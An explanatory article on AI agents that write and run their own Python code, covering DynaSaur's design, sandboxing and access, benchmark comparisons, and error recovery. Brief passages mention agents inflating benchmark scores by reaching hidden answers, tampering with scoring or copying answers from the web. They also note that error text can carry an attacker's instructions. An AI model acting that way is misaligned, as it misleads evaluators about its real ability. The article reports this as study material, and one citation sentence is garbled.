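# AI agents that run their own Python code with open access to the web and the operating system

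## The agent, the kernel and the meaning of "unrestricted"

An AI agent is a language model run in a loop. The model chooses an action, ordinary software carries it out, and the result goes back to the model as text, which the model uses to choose its next action. The set of actions available to the agent is its action space. In most agent systems, the developers fix this set in advance by writing a few functions, such as a web search or a file reader. At each step, the model names one of these functions and fills in its inputs.

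Some agents work without such a menu. At each step the model writes its own short program, called a code action, and the software runs it. The clearest published case is DynaSaur, a system from the University of Maryland and Adobe Research, described in *DynaSaur* (Nguyen, Lai and colleagues, 2024). A later version of the paper (Nguyen, Lai and colleagues, 2025) appeared in October 2025 at COLM, a conference on language modelling. The team ran the system on two OpenAI models from 2024, GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini, and tested it on GAIA, a set of questions for general-purpose assistants. Each question has one short correct answer, but finding it may require using several web pages, a spreadsheet or an image.

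They object to fixed menus of actions because an agent limited to one cannot do what its developers did not foresee, and because nobody can write every function an open-ended setting might require. They add that in a long task such an agent has to put the same small steps together from scratch each time.

### The loop, step by step

A run begins with a prompt that contains the task, about a page of instructions, and descriptions of thirteen ready-made functions. Eleven of these come from AutoGen, Microsoft's toolkit for building agents. They search the web, visit and scroll through pages, download files, look up archived pages, convert files to plain text and answer questions about images. The other two let the agent search functions it wrote earlier and submit its final answer.

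The model replies with a "thought", which briefly explains its plan, and a piece of Python code. The surrounding software passes the code to an IPython kernel, a running Python process that executes whatever code it receives. The output, or the error message if the code fails, is called the observation. The software adds the thought, code and observation to a transcript, which the model reads before it writes its next piece of code. The loop stops when the code calls the function that submits an answer, or after twenty steps.

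Nguyen and colleagues tell the model in its instructions that it has "a Python interpreter with internet access and operating system functionality". They suggest packages for fetching web pages and for reading spreadsheets and PDF files, and tell the model to write code to install any that are missing. The last instruction, in capitals, is not to give up before reaching the step limit.

### From a fixed set to an open one

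Formally, the design is a partially observable Markov decision process, the standard mathematical description of an agent that acts on a world it cannot fully see. It has six parts: a set of tasks U, a set of actions A, a set of states of the world S, a set of observations O, a transition function T and an observation function Z. The transition function takes the current state and an action and gives the probability of each possible next state. The observation function takes the new state and the action and gives the probability of each text the agent might see.

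For a conventional agent, A is a finite list, {a₁, a₂, …, aₙ}. Nguyen and colleagues replace it with A∗, a potentially infinite set of all the actions the agent could propose, each of them a Python function. The other definitions follow suit:

- T : S × A∗ → P(S), where P(S) stands for probability distributions over states;
- Z : S × A∗ → P(O), where P(O) stands for probability distributions over observations.

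Changing A to A∗ considerably expands what the transition function T has to cover. When the agent has a fixed list of functions, a developer can read each one and work out, at least roughly, what it could do to the world. With A∗, T has to cover every change that any Python program could make on that machine, and the program does not exist until the model writes it, seconds before it runs.

The split between T and Z also matters because a program can delete a file and print nothing, which changes the state but leaves the observation blank. Programmers call a change that code makes outside its own variables a side effect. The agent learns of its side effects only to the extent that its code reports them.

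The design uses Python because it is general (it can express solutions to a wide range of tasks) and composable (a new function can call older ones). Composability is also the reason for keeping a library, where the software saves every new function that a code action defines. This library grows as the agent works and would soon overfill the prompt. The prompt therefore always includes the human-written functions, while the agent has to look up the generated ones.

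The agent looks up functions by similarity of meaning. The model must give each new function a one-line description, which an embedding model converts into a vector, or list of numbers. When the agent sends a query, the software converts it in the same way, compares the result with every stored vector by the cosine of the angle between them, and returns the ten closest functions in the next observation. For the main test, the team let the agent build its library on GAIA's validation questions, then froze it before the test questions so that no test answer could depend on another.

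In practice the agent seldom reused its old functions. Nguyen and colleagues report that it tended to write functions too specific to the current task, although it was prompted to write general ones. Even so, the library gives the agent a memory that lasts beyond a single task, and it can run code from one task again in another, on different files and for a different purpose.

### A step that works

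One of the paper's examples shows the loop at its simplest. The task gives a table that defines an operation ∗ on five elements, a to e, and asks which elements appear in any counterexample to commutativity, that is, in any pair for which x ∗ y differs from y ∗ x. A version of the agent that could only call ready-made functions tried to reason its way through the table and answered b, c and e, which is wrong. The full agent wrote this function (the remarks after each # are explanatory additions):

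```python
def find_non_commutative_elements(operation_table):
    counter_example_elements = set()    # nothing found yet
    for x in operation_table:           # take each element in turn
        for y in operation_table:       # and pair it with each element
            if operation_table[x][y] != operation_table[y][x]:  # order matters
                counter_example_elements.update([x, y])         # keep both
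    result = ','.join(sorted(counter_example_elements))         # as text
    return result
```

Below the function, in the same code action, the model copied the table from the task into a variable, `operation_table`, called the function on it and printed the result. The kernel ran the code, checked all twenty-five ordered pairs and found only one mismatch, where b ∗ e is c but e ∗ b is b. The observation was `b,e`. At the next step the model read that output and submitted the correct answer with a single line of code.

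The calculation changed nothing outside the kernel's memory. The program opened no file and contacted no server, but the software would have passed a program that did either to the same kernel in the same way. The prompt's sample of a valid reply, for example, is a function that downloads a web page.

### What an IPython kernel is

IPython is an interactive form of Python, best known as the engine behind Jupyter notebooks, in which data scientists mix code, results and text. Its kernel is a separate process that waits for a message containing code, executes the code, sends back the output and waits again. (The word is an unlucky one. An operating system has a kernel too, the core program that controls the hardware, and the two have nothing to do with each other.)

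Variables persist in an IPython kernel because its process keeps running between one piece of code and the next. When an ordinary script finishes, its process ends and the operating system reclaims the memory that held its variables and functions. In a kernel, they stay in memory, so later code can use what earlier code defined. After the step above, the next code action could have called `find_non_commutative_elements` on a new table without redefining the function. Loaded packages, open connections, a logged-in web session and a change of working folder also persist.

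This saves work, since the agent can load a large spreadsheet once and query it for the rest of the run. It also makes a code action hard to judge in isolation, because the effect of a line such as `clean(data)` depends on how earlier steps defined `clean` and what they put into `data`.

The operating system treats an IPython kernel like any other process that belongs to the user who started it. When code in the kernel tries to open a file, the operating system checks whether that user may open it, regardless of who wrote the code. If a researcher starts the kernel from her own account, the model's code can read and overwrite her documents, launch the programs she could launch and connect to any server her machine can reach. IPython adds no filter of its own, and it sends any line that begins with an exclamation mark to the system's command line.

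A kernel by itself is therefore not a sandbox, which is an environment meant to keep the code's effects away from the host machine. An operator can run a kernel inside a sandbox, but must set that up separately. Without a sandbox, the code is still limited by the permissions of the account it runs under. Code that runs as an ordinary user normally cannot read another user's private files or alter the core of the system.

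### What DynaSaur's designers say about limits

Under a diagram of the design in the 2024 version, Nguyen and colleagues write that they "do not impose any constraints on which entities the agent can interact with". The diagram connects the kernel to the library lookup, the internet and the operating system, which they describe as examples, not a complete list.

The same version ends with a short passage on ethics. It reports that the team had not seen GPT-4o produce harmful code, without a count of the programs they examined or a definition of harm. They propose two safeguards all the same:

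- evaluating the agent inside a container such as Docker, which separates its processes from the rest of the machine;
- research into ways of constraining where the agent's code can execute, so that it stays safe without becoming too restricted to be useful.

Nguyen and colleagues do not say whether they followed their own advice about containers in their GAIA runs. The paper describes a kernel but no isolation around it. DynaSaur is therefore good evidence of how a design with open access works, but not of what its developers exposed to it.

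Outside documentation adds little. The *DynaSaur* entry in the AI Agent Index, a public catalogue of agent systems hosted at MIT, lists "None" for both safety evaluations by the developers and external red-teaming, in which outsiders attack a system to find its weaknesses. It lists "Unknown" for controls and guardrails and for monitoring and shutdown procedures, which leaves open that the developers had controls they never described. At least one cell is doubtful, because the entry marks the model weights as available although DynaSaur called GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini through a Microsoft cloud service. According to the entry, the user supplies the task at the start and otherwise does not interact with the system, so no person checks the model's code before it reaches the kernel.

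### Any program and any entity

"Unrestricted" can mean that the agent may write any program. It can also mean that the program may act on anything its process can reach, including files, websites, accounts and other programs. DynaSaur has both freedoms, and an argument for one is easily mistaken for an argument for the other. Generality and composability are reasons to let an agent write any program. So is the remark by Nguyen and colleagues that acting in code lets an agent, in principle, solve any "Turing-complete problem", by which they presumably mean anything a computer can compute. Such computation needs no internet connection. The function that checked the table for commutativity would have given the same answer on a machine with no network and no valuable files. Nguyen and colleagues address access to other systems separately, when they observe that Python's many third-party packages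 let the agent work with a wide range of systems and tools.

Each freedom can exist without the other. The restricted version of DynaSaur could not write functions, but its small set of ready-made ones included functions for visiting pages and downloading files from any address it supplied, which gave it access to much of the public web. Conversely, an agent may be free to write any Python in a kernel that contains only a copy of one spreadsheet. Its programs can be as varied as DynaSaur's, but their authority, meaning everything they are permitted to read, change or contact, is limited to that file.

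In the formal terms above, the freedom to write any program lies in A∗, and the freedom to touch any entity lies in T, which determines what a given program does to the world. An operator who cuts off the network changes T but not A∗. The model can still write a program that tries to contact a server, but the program fails, and the agent's next observation is an error message.

An operator could instead try to withhold authority by screening programs and letting the kernel run only those that look harmless, but this is much harder to get right. Python has many ways to delete a file, so banning one command leaves the others available. The file's name doesn't have to appear in the code either, because a program can work it out while running or read it from a web page it has just downloaded.

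## What writing its own code adds to an agent's performance

An agent that works from a menu usually writes each call as a short record in JSON, a plain-text format for structured data. If a task needs the same three functions for each of ten cities, the model has to write thirty records and copy each intermediate result into the record that follows. In Python, the model can write a single loop that uses variables to pass results from one function to the next and puts only the final answer back into the transcript.

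In *Executable Code Actions Elicit Better LLM Agents*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2024) based much of their case for code actions on this difference. They also had other reasons for their design, which they called CodeAct. Programmers have already published Python packages for many kinds of jobs, so nobody has to write a special tool for each one. Language models see large amounts of code in training, and far less text in any particular tool-calling format. Python also produces error messages that a model can use to fix a failed attempt. DynaSaur's designers also wanted their system to handle unforeseen tasks.

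### Early results from CodeAct

Wang and colleagues tested 17 models, from small open ones to the leading commercial ones of late 2023. Their first test used tasks that needed only one function call, so loops and variables could not help. Most models still did about as well in code as in the other formats, or better. The open models did worst with JSON, but the commercial ones did reasonably well with it. Wang and colleagues suggest this may be because the developers had trained the commercial models on JSON.

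The second test had 82 tasks in areas such as finance, travel planning and web browsing, which typically needed several functions over several turns. The models called hand-made functions in Python, JSON or plain text with a fixed format, and had up to ten turns to reach the exact answer. The best model, a preview version of GPT-4, solved 74.4% of the tasks with Python, 53.7% with text and 52.4% with JSON. It took an average of 5.5 turns with Python, compared with 7.7 with text and 7.6 with JSON.

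Weaker models gained less from code, and less consistently. Code had the highest success rate for 12 of the 17 models, but two of those were ties, and in one of the ties the model solved nothing in any format. Claude Instant did much better with JSON (31.7%) than with code (20.7%). The strongest open model also did better with JSON, though only by two tasks. All these models are long out of date, so the figures are mainly of historical interest. Wang and colleagues noticed at the time that code's advantage grew with the model's ability.

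Hugging Face, which hosts open models and datasets, also designed its open copy of OpenAI's Deep Research to act by writing code. This cut the number of steps by about 30%, according to The Decoder's *Hugging Face works to replicate OpenAI's Deep Research capabilities*.

### DynaSaur's gains, part by part

DynaSaur correctly answered 38.21% of GAIA's test questions using GPT-4o. Nguyen and colleagues reran two competing agents on the same model; an earlier agent from Hugging Face scored 29.00%, and one called Sibyl scored 26.58%. GPT-4o without agent software scored 9.30%. With the smaller GPT-4o mini, DynaSaur scored 26.91% and Hugging Face's agent scored 22.67%.

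Whole agents differ in too many ways for such a ranking to show what any one feature contributes. The team therefore ran an ablation, an experiment that removes parts of a system to measure each part's contribution. Using GPT-4o and GAIA's validation set, they varied whether the agent had the human-made tools, could write new functions and kept functions from earlier tasks. The counts in the last column are calculated from the reported percentages, which fit a set of 165 questions.

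| What the agent had | Correct | Questions |
|---|---|---|
| Self-written functions, no human-made tools | 21.82% | 36 |
| Self-written functions, kept between tasks, no human-made tools | 23.03% | 38 |
| Human-made tools only | 35.15% | 58 |
| Human-made tools and self-written functions | 38.79% | 64 |
| Human-made tools and self-written functions, kept between tasks | 41.82% | 69 |

Writing functions added 3.64 percentage points, or six questions, to what the agent could do with human-made tools alone. Keeping them added another 3.03 points, or five questions. The human-made tools were worth far more. An agent that already wrote and kept functions gained 18.79 points, or 31 questions, when it received them. (Nguyen and colleagues give relative increases of 10.36%, 7.81% and 81.59%, which a quick reader can mistake for percentage points.)

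The weakest agent in the table could write any program and reach the web through Python. It scored 13 points below an agent that could not write functions but had decent tools for searching, browsing and reading files. For GPT-4o, at least, freedom to write code was a poor substitute for tools already built and tested. When the agent had those tools, it used them often and wrote new functions much less often.

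A difference of five or six questions out of 165 is also small. The team ran GPT-4o at a setting that makes its answers vary from run to run, and did not have the budget to measure the variation. They did see signs of it, as the score on the easiest questions was highest when they had deleted a quarter of the stored functions. Most of the gain from keeping functions came from the 26 hardest questions, where the number of correct answers rose from four to seven.

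### The spreadsheet with coloured cells

The best example of what self-written code adds is a GAIA task with an Excel file in which coloured cells form a map. The agent has to move across the map by the task's rules and give the colour of the cell it occupies after the eleventh turn. AutoGen's file reader converts the spreadsheet to text and drops the colours. The version of DynaSaur that could only call ready-made functions used this reader repeatedly until it ran out of steps. The full version also tried the reader first, but then it opened the file with openpyxl, a Python package for Excel files, wrote a function to trace the route, and got the right answer.

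The most persuasive argument for code actions is that developers seldom know in advance which detail of a file will matter. A better file reader could have prevented this failure, but the makers of a widely used toolkit had missed the detail that mattered here.

To find out how typical the case was, the team collected the questions that the full agent got right and the restricted agent got wrong, 22 by their count. OpenAI's o1-preview model compared the two transcripts for each question, and the researchers sorted its reports by cause. In 61.91% of cases, the restricted agent lacked a working tool for the job. In 9.52%, it failed to follow the instructions, for example by giving the wrong unit. The other 28.57% had other causes, such as a search that found nothing useful. These percentages match 13, 2 and 6 tasks out of 21 but no possible split of 22, so one task seems to be missing from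 the count.

Thirteen tasks is reasonable support for the claim that missing tools hold an agent back, but the selection favours the full agent. The full agent solved 22 questions that the restricted agent missed, yet its total is only eleven higher. If both figures come from the same runs, the restricted agent must have solved about eleven questions that the full agent missed, and the team did not analyse those. A smaller problem is that the judge, o1-preview, received the correct answer and an instruction to explain whether the ability to write functions had made the difference, which tends to encourage a yes.

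### Newer models and structured calls

Current models still tend to perform better when they act by writing code than when they make tool calls in JSON, but the size of the gain depends heavily on the set-up. In *The Bitter Lesson of Tool Calling*, Patel, Sen and colleagues (2026) tested 14 Anthropic and OpenAI models on 309 problems from BFCL v4, a standard benchmark for function calling. Eleven did at least as well in code as in JSON. Of these, two versions of GPT-5.6 gained 10.6 points each, and the other nine gained 0 to 6.5 points. Most scores had a margin of error of four or five points.

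The remaining three models, GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.4 mini, lost between 20 and 27 points because of a trivial formatting error. In scripts of more than one line, they wrote the characters `\n` instead of real line breaks, and Python rejected the scripts. Patel and colleagues counted any such failure as a wrong answer, so the models couldn't read the error and try again, as they could have in DynaSaur's loop. The researchers describe the split as one between older and newer generations, but the dates don't quite fit, since GPT-5.4 mini (March 2026) had the problem and GPT-5 nano (August 2025) did not.

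Code helped most when a task needed many calls. With chains of twelve or more, it beat JSON by 18.8 points. Claude Sonnet 5 began to omit calls in JSON when a task required about 70 at once, but in code it made all 100 when asked for 100. In the chain tests, the functions were stand-ins that returned their own inputs, so the model had to work out each intermediate value itself before writing the script. Patel and colleagues therefore did not test what may be code's main advantage, which is that a variable can carry a real result from one function to the next.

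Rai (2026), in *Beyond Plain MCP*, did test that, in a simulated company with 42 tools for things like billing, calendars and customer records. He fixed his analysis plan before running three open-weight models on 119 tasks, and judged success by the final state of the simulated company. Code raised the success rate of Qwen3.8-27B from 85.7% to 99.2%, and that of Nemotron 3 Nano from 36.1% to 55.5%. Gemma 4 rose only from 86.6% to 89.1%, which could be chance. With code, all three models processed 70% to 90% less text.

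Part of that saving may come from how the agents found their tools rather than from code. The agents that used JSON had every tool's description in their prompt at every turn, while the agents that used code searched for the tools they needed. Rai also ran a fairer comparison, in which a separate small model chose the tools for both kinds of agent. Code still did better: 98.3% against 82.4% for Qwen, 93.3% against 86.6% for Gemma and 67.2% against 56.3% for Nemotron. His main measure combined success with text processed and time taken. On that measure, only Qwen's advantage remained after he accounted for the 119 tasks coming from just 21 templates.

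The most useful result for anyone building such an agent is that some models need documentation to do well in code. Rai had given the agents a short description of what each function returns, such as the names of the fields in a customer record. Without these descriptions, success in code fell to 66.4% for Gemma and 16.0% for Nemotron, well below what the same models achieved in JSON. Qwen barely changed. The drops probably occurred because a model writing a program has to name the parts of a result before seeing it, whereas a model making one call at a time can read the result first.

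Yang, Yu and Desell (2026), in *When Does Restricting a Coding Agent to execute_code Help?*, replaced all the tools of two commercial coding agents, Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, with one that runs Python and shell commands. Success rates stayed within three points of the originals. Costs changed more, with Claude Code 24.6% cheaper than its cheapest rival set-up on computing tasks and Codex 19.9% cheaper on repairs to existing software. The other two cost differences, one in each direction, could be chance. Both agents could already run shell commands, so the experiment measures the value of specialised tools for searching and editing files more than the value of code itself.

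The move to code has a price in security. *From Tool Orchestration to Code Execution*, *From Tool Orchestration to Code Execution* (2026)

### Code without open access

None of these researchers compared an agent with open access to the network and files to the same agent under restrictions. In DynaSaur's ablation, both versions had web access, and the one that could write functions answered six more questions correctly. Yang and colleagues switched off permission prompts and sandboxing in every condition, so their results cannot separate the effect of writing code from that of open access either.

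The evidence suggests that an agent keeps much of the benefit on a closed machine. Rai's tools were simulations that didn't connect to real services, and code still raised success by 13 and 19 points for two of his models. DynaSaur's winning program in the Excel task needed one local file and one package, which an operator can install before the agent starts.

Many GAIA questions, by contrast, require the web, and an agent without it would score much lower. It is unclear whether a controlled set of web tools would serve as well as an unrestricted connection. It might not, because an open connection lets an agent install a package that nobody thought to provide, or fetch data from a site that the supplied browser handles badly. A test would need to run the same model on the same questions, with the same freedom to write programs, once with an open network, once with a list of approved sites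 and once with no network. Without such a test, DynaSaur's scores are evidence for letting agents write code, but provide very little evidence about how much that code should be able to reach.

### Answers on the open web

Web access complicates such an experiment because it can raise an agent's score without making the agent any better at the task. Researchers often publish benchmark questions together with the answers, and other people repeat them in papers, code repositories and forum posts. An agent that searches the web for the wording of a question may find one of these pages and copy the answer, which automatic scoring then counts as a success. An agent that writes its own code can also download an entire dataset and search it for the question.

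GAIA's validation set includes the answers, but its test set does not. DynaSaur's 38.21% on the test questions is therefore less likely to be inflated by copied answers than the ablation scores, which came from the validation questions. Nguyen and colleagues describe no check for copying. Every version in the ablation could reach the web, so copying could have raised any of the five scores, and the published figures don't show whether it did.

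Agents can also inflate their benchmark results by getting at hidden answers or tampering with the scoring, as Thaman (2026) and Atinafu and Cohen (2026) showed. Shi, Tsien and colleagues (2026), who cite this work in *VEX-BENCH*, had to guard against such cheating without cutting off the web. Each of their 75 cases gives the agent a software project and the catalogue number of a known security flaw in a package that the project uses. The agent has to look up the flaw online and decide whether it affects the project.

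Their main protection is that the answers are not online. Security experts and software engineers labelled every case by hand, taking about half an hour on each, and the team ran the agents in containers without the labels or scoring files. The cases came from public discussions, which could still contain hints. Shi and colleagues looked for signs that these discussions revealed the answers or that the models had memorised them, and found no meaningful evidence of either.

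A copy of a software project can also contain the answer. Git, the standard system for tracking changes to code, stores a project's history, which may include the fix that the agent is supposed to write. Shi and colleagues deleted this history before the agent started. Yang and colleagues did the same, and added the tests used for grading only after the agent had finished. These steps keep the agent from finding the answer in its local copy, but an agent with an open internet connection could still download the current version of the project, in which the developers have already fixed the bug.

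## Execution errors returned as observations

An agent that can read the error messages from its code, as in DynaSaur or CodeAct, can try to correct a faulty program at the next step. How much this helps depends on what the message contains and whether the mistake produces a message at all.

### What the kernel sends back

Jupyter publishes a specification for the messages that pass between an IPython kernel and the program that controls it. The kernel's reply to each piece of code states whether the code ran to the end. The kernel can also send:

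- printed text, in one stream for ordinary output and another for warnings and diagnostics;
- the value of the last line, if that line is an expression such as `total` (an assignment such as `total = 5` returns nothing);
- an error, made up of the name of its type, a message and a traceback, which lists the lines of code that led to it.

In a notebook, these appear as coloured text, tables and charts. A language model needs plain text, so the surrounding program joins the pieces into one string, removes the codes that colour the traceback and adds the result to the transcript. It usually also cuts any text beyond a set length, because a single `print` call can produce more than the model can process.

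Python puts the type and message of an error at the end of a traceback, after a list of calls that can run to dozens of lines if the failure happened deep inside a package. A program that keeps only the first thousand characters may cut the line the model needs most. It is safer to keep the beginning and the end, and to state how much is missing. Ordinary output that has been shortened needs the same note, or the model may mistake the first fifty rows of a table for the whole table.

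### An error and its repair

Suppose an agent has to add up the sales recorded in a file. The model writes:

```python
import csv

total = 0
with open("sales.csv") as f:
    for row in csv.DictReader(f):
        total += float(row["amount"])
print(total)
```

Partway through the file, the program meets an amount with a comma in it. The kernel sends back an error, which looks roughly like this:

```
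ValueError                                Traceback (most recent call last)
Cell In[3], line 6
      4 with open("sales.csv") as f:
      5     for row in csv.DictReader(f):
----> 6         total += float(row["amount"])
      7 print(total)

ValueError: could not convert string to float: '1,200.50'
```

The arrow marks the line that failed, and the last line shows the text that caused the trouble. The model can infer that the file uses commas in large amounts and that `float`, which turns text into a number, does not accept them. It changes line 6 and sends the whole program again:

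```python
        total += float(row["amount"].replace(",", ""))
```

This time the observation is the total. Nobody had to open the file, describe the fault to the model or even know that it existed. Most software already has error messages in ordinary language, because its developers wrote them for human programmers. Wang and colleagues point out that with JSON or text calls, a developer has to write the feedback or pass on errors from the program behind each tool.

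Some error messages are less clear about the cause. *CP-Agent* (Szeider, 2025) describes an agent that uses a persistent IPython kernel, much as DynaSaur does, to solve scheduling problems and logic puzzles. In one puzzle, the agent had to work out which digit each letter stood for in an addition of 20-digit numbers. It tried to treat each number as a single variable, which was too large for the solving software. The error was a `TypeError` about "incompatible constructor arguments", with no mention of size, so the model had to diagnose the problem itself. It then rewrote the addition column by column with carried digits, as a person would on paper, and solved the puzzle.

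Wang and colleagues tried to teach this skill to smaller open models. They collected 7,139 runs by earlier GPT and Claude models, favouring those in which the model corrected an earlier error. After training on these runs and on general conversations, a version of Mistral 7B solved 12.2% of 82 multi-step tasks, while the standard version solved none. A version of Llama 2 with the same training still solved none. The team tested the effect of the whole dataset but not of the corrected errors alone, so it is unclear how much of Mistral's gain came from them.

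### How often agents recover

Commercial coding agents recover from most of the errors that software reports to them. *LH-Bench* (Gupta and Chandwani, 2026) examined 96 runs in which Claude Code, Codex and Google's Gemini CLI turned designs from Figma, a program for drawing interfaces, into working web pages. A language model searched the transcripts and found that the agents had recovered from 415 of 590 errors, or 70.3%.

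| Kind of error | Errors | Recovered |
|---|---|---|
| Failed tool call | 419 | 66.3% |
| Git | 64 | 75.0% |
| Syntax | 33 | 90.9% |
| Dependency (packages the code relies on) | 28 | 78.6% |
| Rejected preview | 18 | 88.9% |
| Build | 11 | 100.0% |
| Type | 7 | 85.7% |
| Configuration | 6 | 16.7% |
| Runtime | 4 | 75.0% |

Gupta and Chandwani conclude that recovery depends mainly on how clear the error message is. They contrast the precise messages from syntax, type and build errors with the vague ones from configuration errors. The explanation is plausible, but it relies on only six configuration errors. A missing bracket may also be easier to fix than a wrong setting, whatever the message. Only four of the errors were runtime errors, the type closest to an exception in a running Python program.

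They also credit automatic checks that ran after certain steps and returned a diagnosis with a suggested next action, but their figures offer little support for this. Codex could not use these checks and received only raw tool output, yet it had the highest recovery rate, at 74.0%. Claude Code recovered from 71.1% of its errors and Gemini CLI from 63.6%.

A high recovery rate did not mean that an agent finished more often. Codex put its pages online in 21 of 34 runs, while Gemini CLI did so in all 30. The runs averaged about six errors each. If every unrepaired error had ended the run, and each error had an independent 70% chance of being repaired, only about one run in eight would have put its pages online, but 78 of the 96 did. Many of the unrepaired errors must therefore have been harmless, or the agents must have worked around them.

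Recovery is less common when a study also counts mistakes that produce no error message. In *When to Intervene?*, Duan, Jia and colleagues (2026) studied agents that operate desktop programs and websites, mostly through the screen, instead of writing code. Two language models marked the errors in 1,259 runs, and three researchers checked every one. The agents recovered from 725 of 1,403 errors (about 52%), with rates of 54.8% on desktop tasks and 32.8% on web tasks. The records of the web tasks had no screenshots, which gave the researchers less evidence of recovery and may explain part of the difference.

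In one run, an agent looking for a flight selected the browser's address bar instead of the departure field and typed "SEA" into it. No error appeared, but the agent noticed the mistake at the next step and, three steps later, reopened the airline's site to continue the search. The median recovery took two steps on desktop tasks and three on web tasks, and the slowest took 78.

The choice of model affected error recovery. On tasks where all three desktop agents made errors, Claude 3.7 Sonnet recovered from 43.8% of them and the later Claude Sonnet 4.5 from 64.4%.

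Among the 727 runs with at least one error, the agent completed the task in 60.0% of those where it recovered from every error, 18.0% of those where it recovered from only some, and 20.6% of those where it recovered from none. Partial recovery requires at least two errors, so those runs probably involved harder tasks to begin with, and their low completion rate doesn't prove that partial recovery is useless. An agent can still have a good average recovery rate and complete few tasks.

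Szeider's results come from a set-up much closer to DynaSaur's. Using Claude Sonnet 4.5, the agent solved all 101 problems in a standard collection in each of three runs. The best earlier result, from a method without such a loop, was about 70%. The two figures are not comparable because the earlier method used an older model, and Szeider had since clarified 31 of the problem statements and corrected 19 of the reference solutions. The agent also solved about a fifth of the problems by executing code only once, so it had nothing to repair.

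None of these studies ran the same agent with and without error messages, so they don't show how much the messages contribute. Research in this area has mostly described individual recoveries and methods, as *Recoverability Has a Law* (2026) points out, and has not established how recovery varies with the cost or length of a task.

### Wrong results without an error

Python raises an error when it cannot carry out an instruction, but not when it carries out an instruction that is wrong. For example, twelve hundred may appear as `1.200` in a German sales file, and `float` converts this to 1.2. The program then runs to the end and prints a total that is far too low, and nothing in the observation distinguishes this from a correct run.

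Agents that use the web have many chances to make this kind of mistake. The Python package `requests` treats a "page not found" reply as a normal response unless the code checks for it. A program that extracts figures from the page may then take them from the error page, or find none and report zero. A system command run through IPython's exclamation mark can also fail without raising a Python error. AutoGen's file reader similarly dropped the cell colours from DynaSaur's spreadsheet and returned readable text with no sign that anything was missing.

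The model can also hide an error itself. Faced with the comma in the sales file, it might have written:

```python
        try:
            total += float(row["amount"])
        except ValueError:
            pass
```

This makes Python skip any row it cannot convert, which removes the traceback but also drops every sale of a thousand or more. Such handlers can be useful, for example to retry a failed connection. A safer version here would print the number of skipped rows, so that the next observation still showed the problem.

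Errors can also get lost between the kernel and the user. Park, in *Unveiling AI Agent Vulnerabilities Part II*, describes a case that the security company Trend Micro found in June 2024. ChatGPT's data-analysis service ran Python in a Jupyter kernel, and a web application passed files and results between the kernel and the rest of the service. When the researchers uploaded an Excel file containing a hyperlink, the kernel hit an unhandled error while reading it. The web application mishandled the error, and the user saw only a generic message that didn't give the cause. A patch in December 2024 improved error handling and file checks.

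Park presents the case as a weakness that attackers could use to crash a service or steal data. In the reported incident, the file caused only a failure and an unhelpful message. The incident better supports one of the article's recommendations, to catch, clean and log errors at every stage. Cleaning matters because an error message may repeat text from an uploaded file or a web page, including an attacker's instructions.

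The model sometimes invents a value it has not seen. Wang and colleagues warn that their trained agent may imagine the content of a variable without printing it. This can easily happen with a kernel because, after a line such as `total = add_up(rows)`, the value is in memory but the observation is empty, and the model may continue with a plausible number it made up. The surrounding program can reduce the risk by stating that the code produced no output. In DynaSaur, the model submits its answer by calling a function, so it can also pass the variable directly instead of retyping the value.

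Beyond that, the agent has to check the result itself. Szeider instructs the agent to test its solutions against the problem's requirements. This works well for puzzles, where checking an answer is usually much easier than finding one. For the sales file, the agent could print the number of rows and the largest and smallest amounts. An amount of 1.2 among sales in the hundreds would at least look suspicious.

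### Functions that ran once

DynaSaur stores the functions its agent writes, so a silent error in one of them can spread to later tasks. According to the caption of the system's diagram, the library keeps functions that "execute successfully", but the formula in the text adds every new function.

Either way, the test is weak. Python doesn't run the code inside a function until the function is called, so a code action that defines a function but never calls it can finish without an error even if the function would crash on first use. If the action does call the function, a successful run shows only that the function didn't crash on that input.

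Nguyen and colleagues print a good example among their failed functions. According to its description, it counts the slides in a presentation that mention crustaceans. It has a built-in list of four names, including crayfish and Yeti crab, and does the following:

```python
for crustacean in crustaceans:
    if crustacean in slide_text:
        count += 1
```

The function counts how many of the four names occur anywhere in the text, so ten slides about crayfish give a count of one, and a single slide that mentions all four animals gives a count of four. It gives the right answer if each name appears on a separate slide, which may have been the case in the presentation it was written for. Nguyen and colleagues class a function as failed if it contains fixed values or is too specific to reuse. By that standard, this function fails because of its fixed list of names, but it also counts names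 rather than slides. The agent searches its library by description, and this function's description could look like a perfect match for a later task.

Some systems have used stricter tests. Nguyen and colleagues mention an earlier system by Cai and colleagues, in which a language model wrote a function from three worked examples and then checked it on three more. Voyager, an agent that plays the video game Minecraft, relied on self-verification as well as execution errors to build its library of skills, according to *Diagnosis Before Recovery* (2026). Such tests need a way to tell a right result from a wrong one, and a question about an unfamiliar file seldom comes with worked examples. *Diagnosis Before Recovery* also notes that many tasks outside programming lack the kind of feedback a compiler gives. An agent such as DynaSaur gets error messages about its code but no equivalent feedback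 on its answers.

### Runs that get stuck

An agent may also see that something is wrong but be unable to fix it. For example, the restricted version of DynaSaur kept calling the file reader, which ignored colours, until it ran out of its twenty steps.

Repeated attempts use many tokens, the word fragments in which models process text, because the model rereads the growing transcript at every step. Szeider's agent eventually solved the problem that took it the most attempts, but it executed code 28 times on average and read 737,000 tokens, compared with an average of 37,000 across all problems. In a separate test of six models on ten problems, some runs hit a twenty-minute limit. According to their logs, the agents were not getting closer to a solution, so more time would probably not have helped.

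Duan and colleagues built a system that predicts, when an error occurs, whether the agent will fail to fix it, based on the task and up to five recent steps. On the desktop tasks, it caught 59% to 75% of the errors that the agents did not fix, depending on the model, and about 70% of its warnings were correct. They did not test whether acting on the warnings would have improved the results.

In other cases the kernel has no error to return. If a program runs for too long, the surrounding software may stop waiting for it. The software can then interrupt the kernel, which stops the code with an error but keeps the variables. Otherwise the code keeps running and may keep changing files or websites, and the next code action can't start until it finishes.

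A kernel can also die, for instance when a program uses so much memory that the operating system ends the process. A dead process can't return a traceback, and all its variables are lost. If the surrounding software starts a new kernel without telling the model, the next code action may fail with a `NameError`. A misspelt variable causes the same error, so the model may waste steps looking for a typo. Szeider also made the kernel available to other agents, with separate tools to check its status, interrupt it and reset it, so an agent can find out what has happened.

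### What a failed program has already done

Python runs a program one instruction at a time, and an error does not undo the instructions before it, so after most errors other than syntax errors, part of the program has already taken effect. A syntax error prevents any of the code action from running, because Python checks the grammar of the whole action first.

Suppose the model writes a loop that sends invoices to five customers:

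```python
for customer in customers:
    send_invoice(customer)
```

The program sends three invoices and fails on the fourth because that customer's record has no address. The model reads the traceback, adds the address and runs the whole code action again, just as it did with the sales file. The second run sends all five invoices, so the agent has now sent eight, three of them duplicates.

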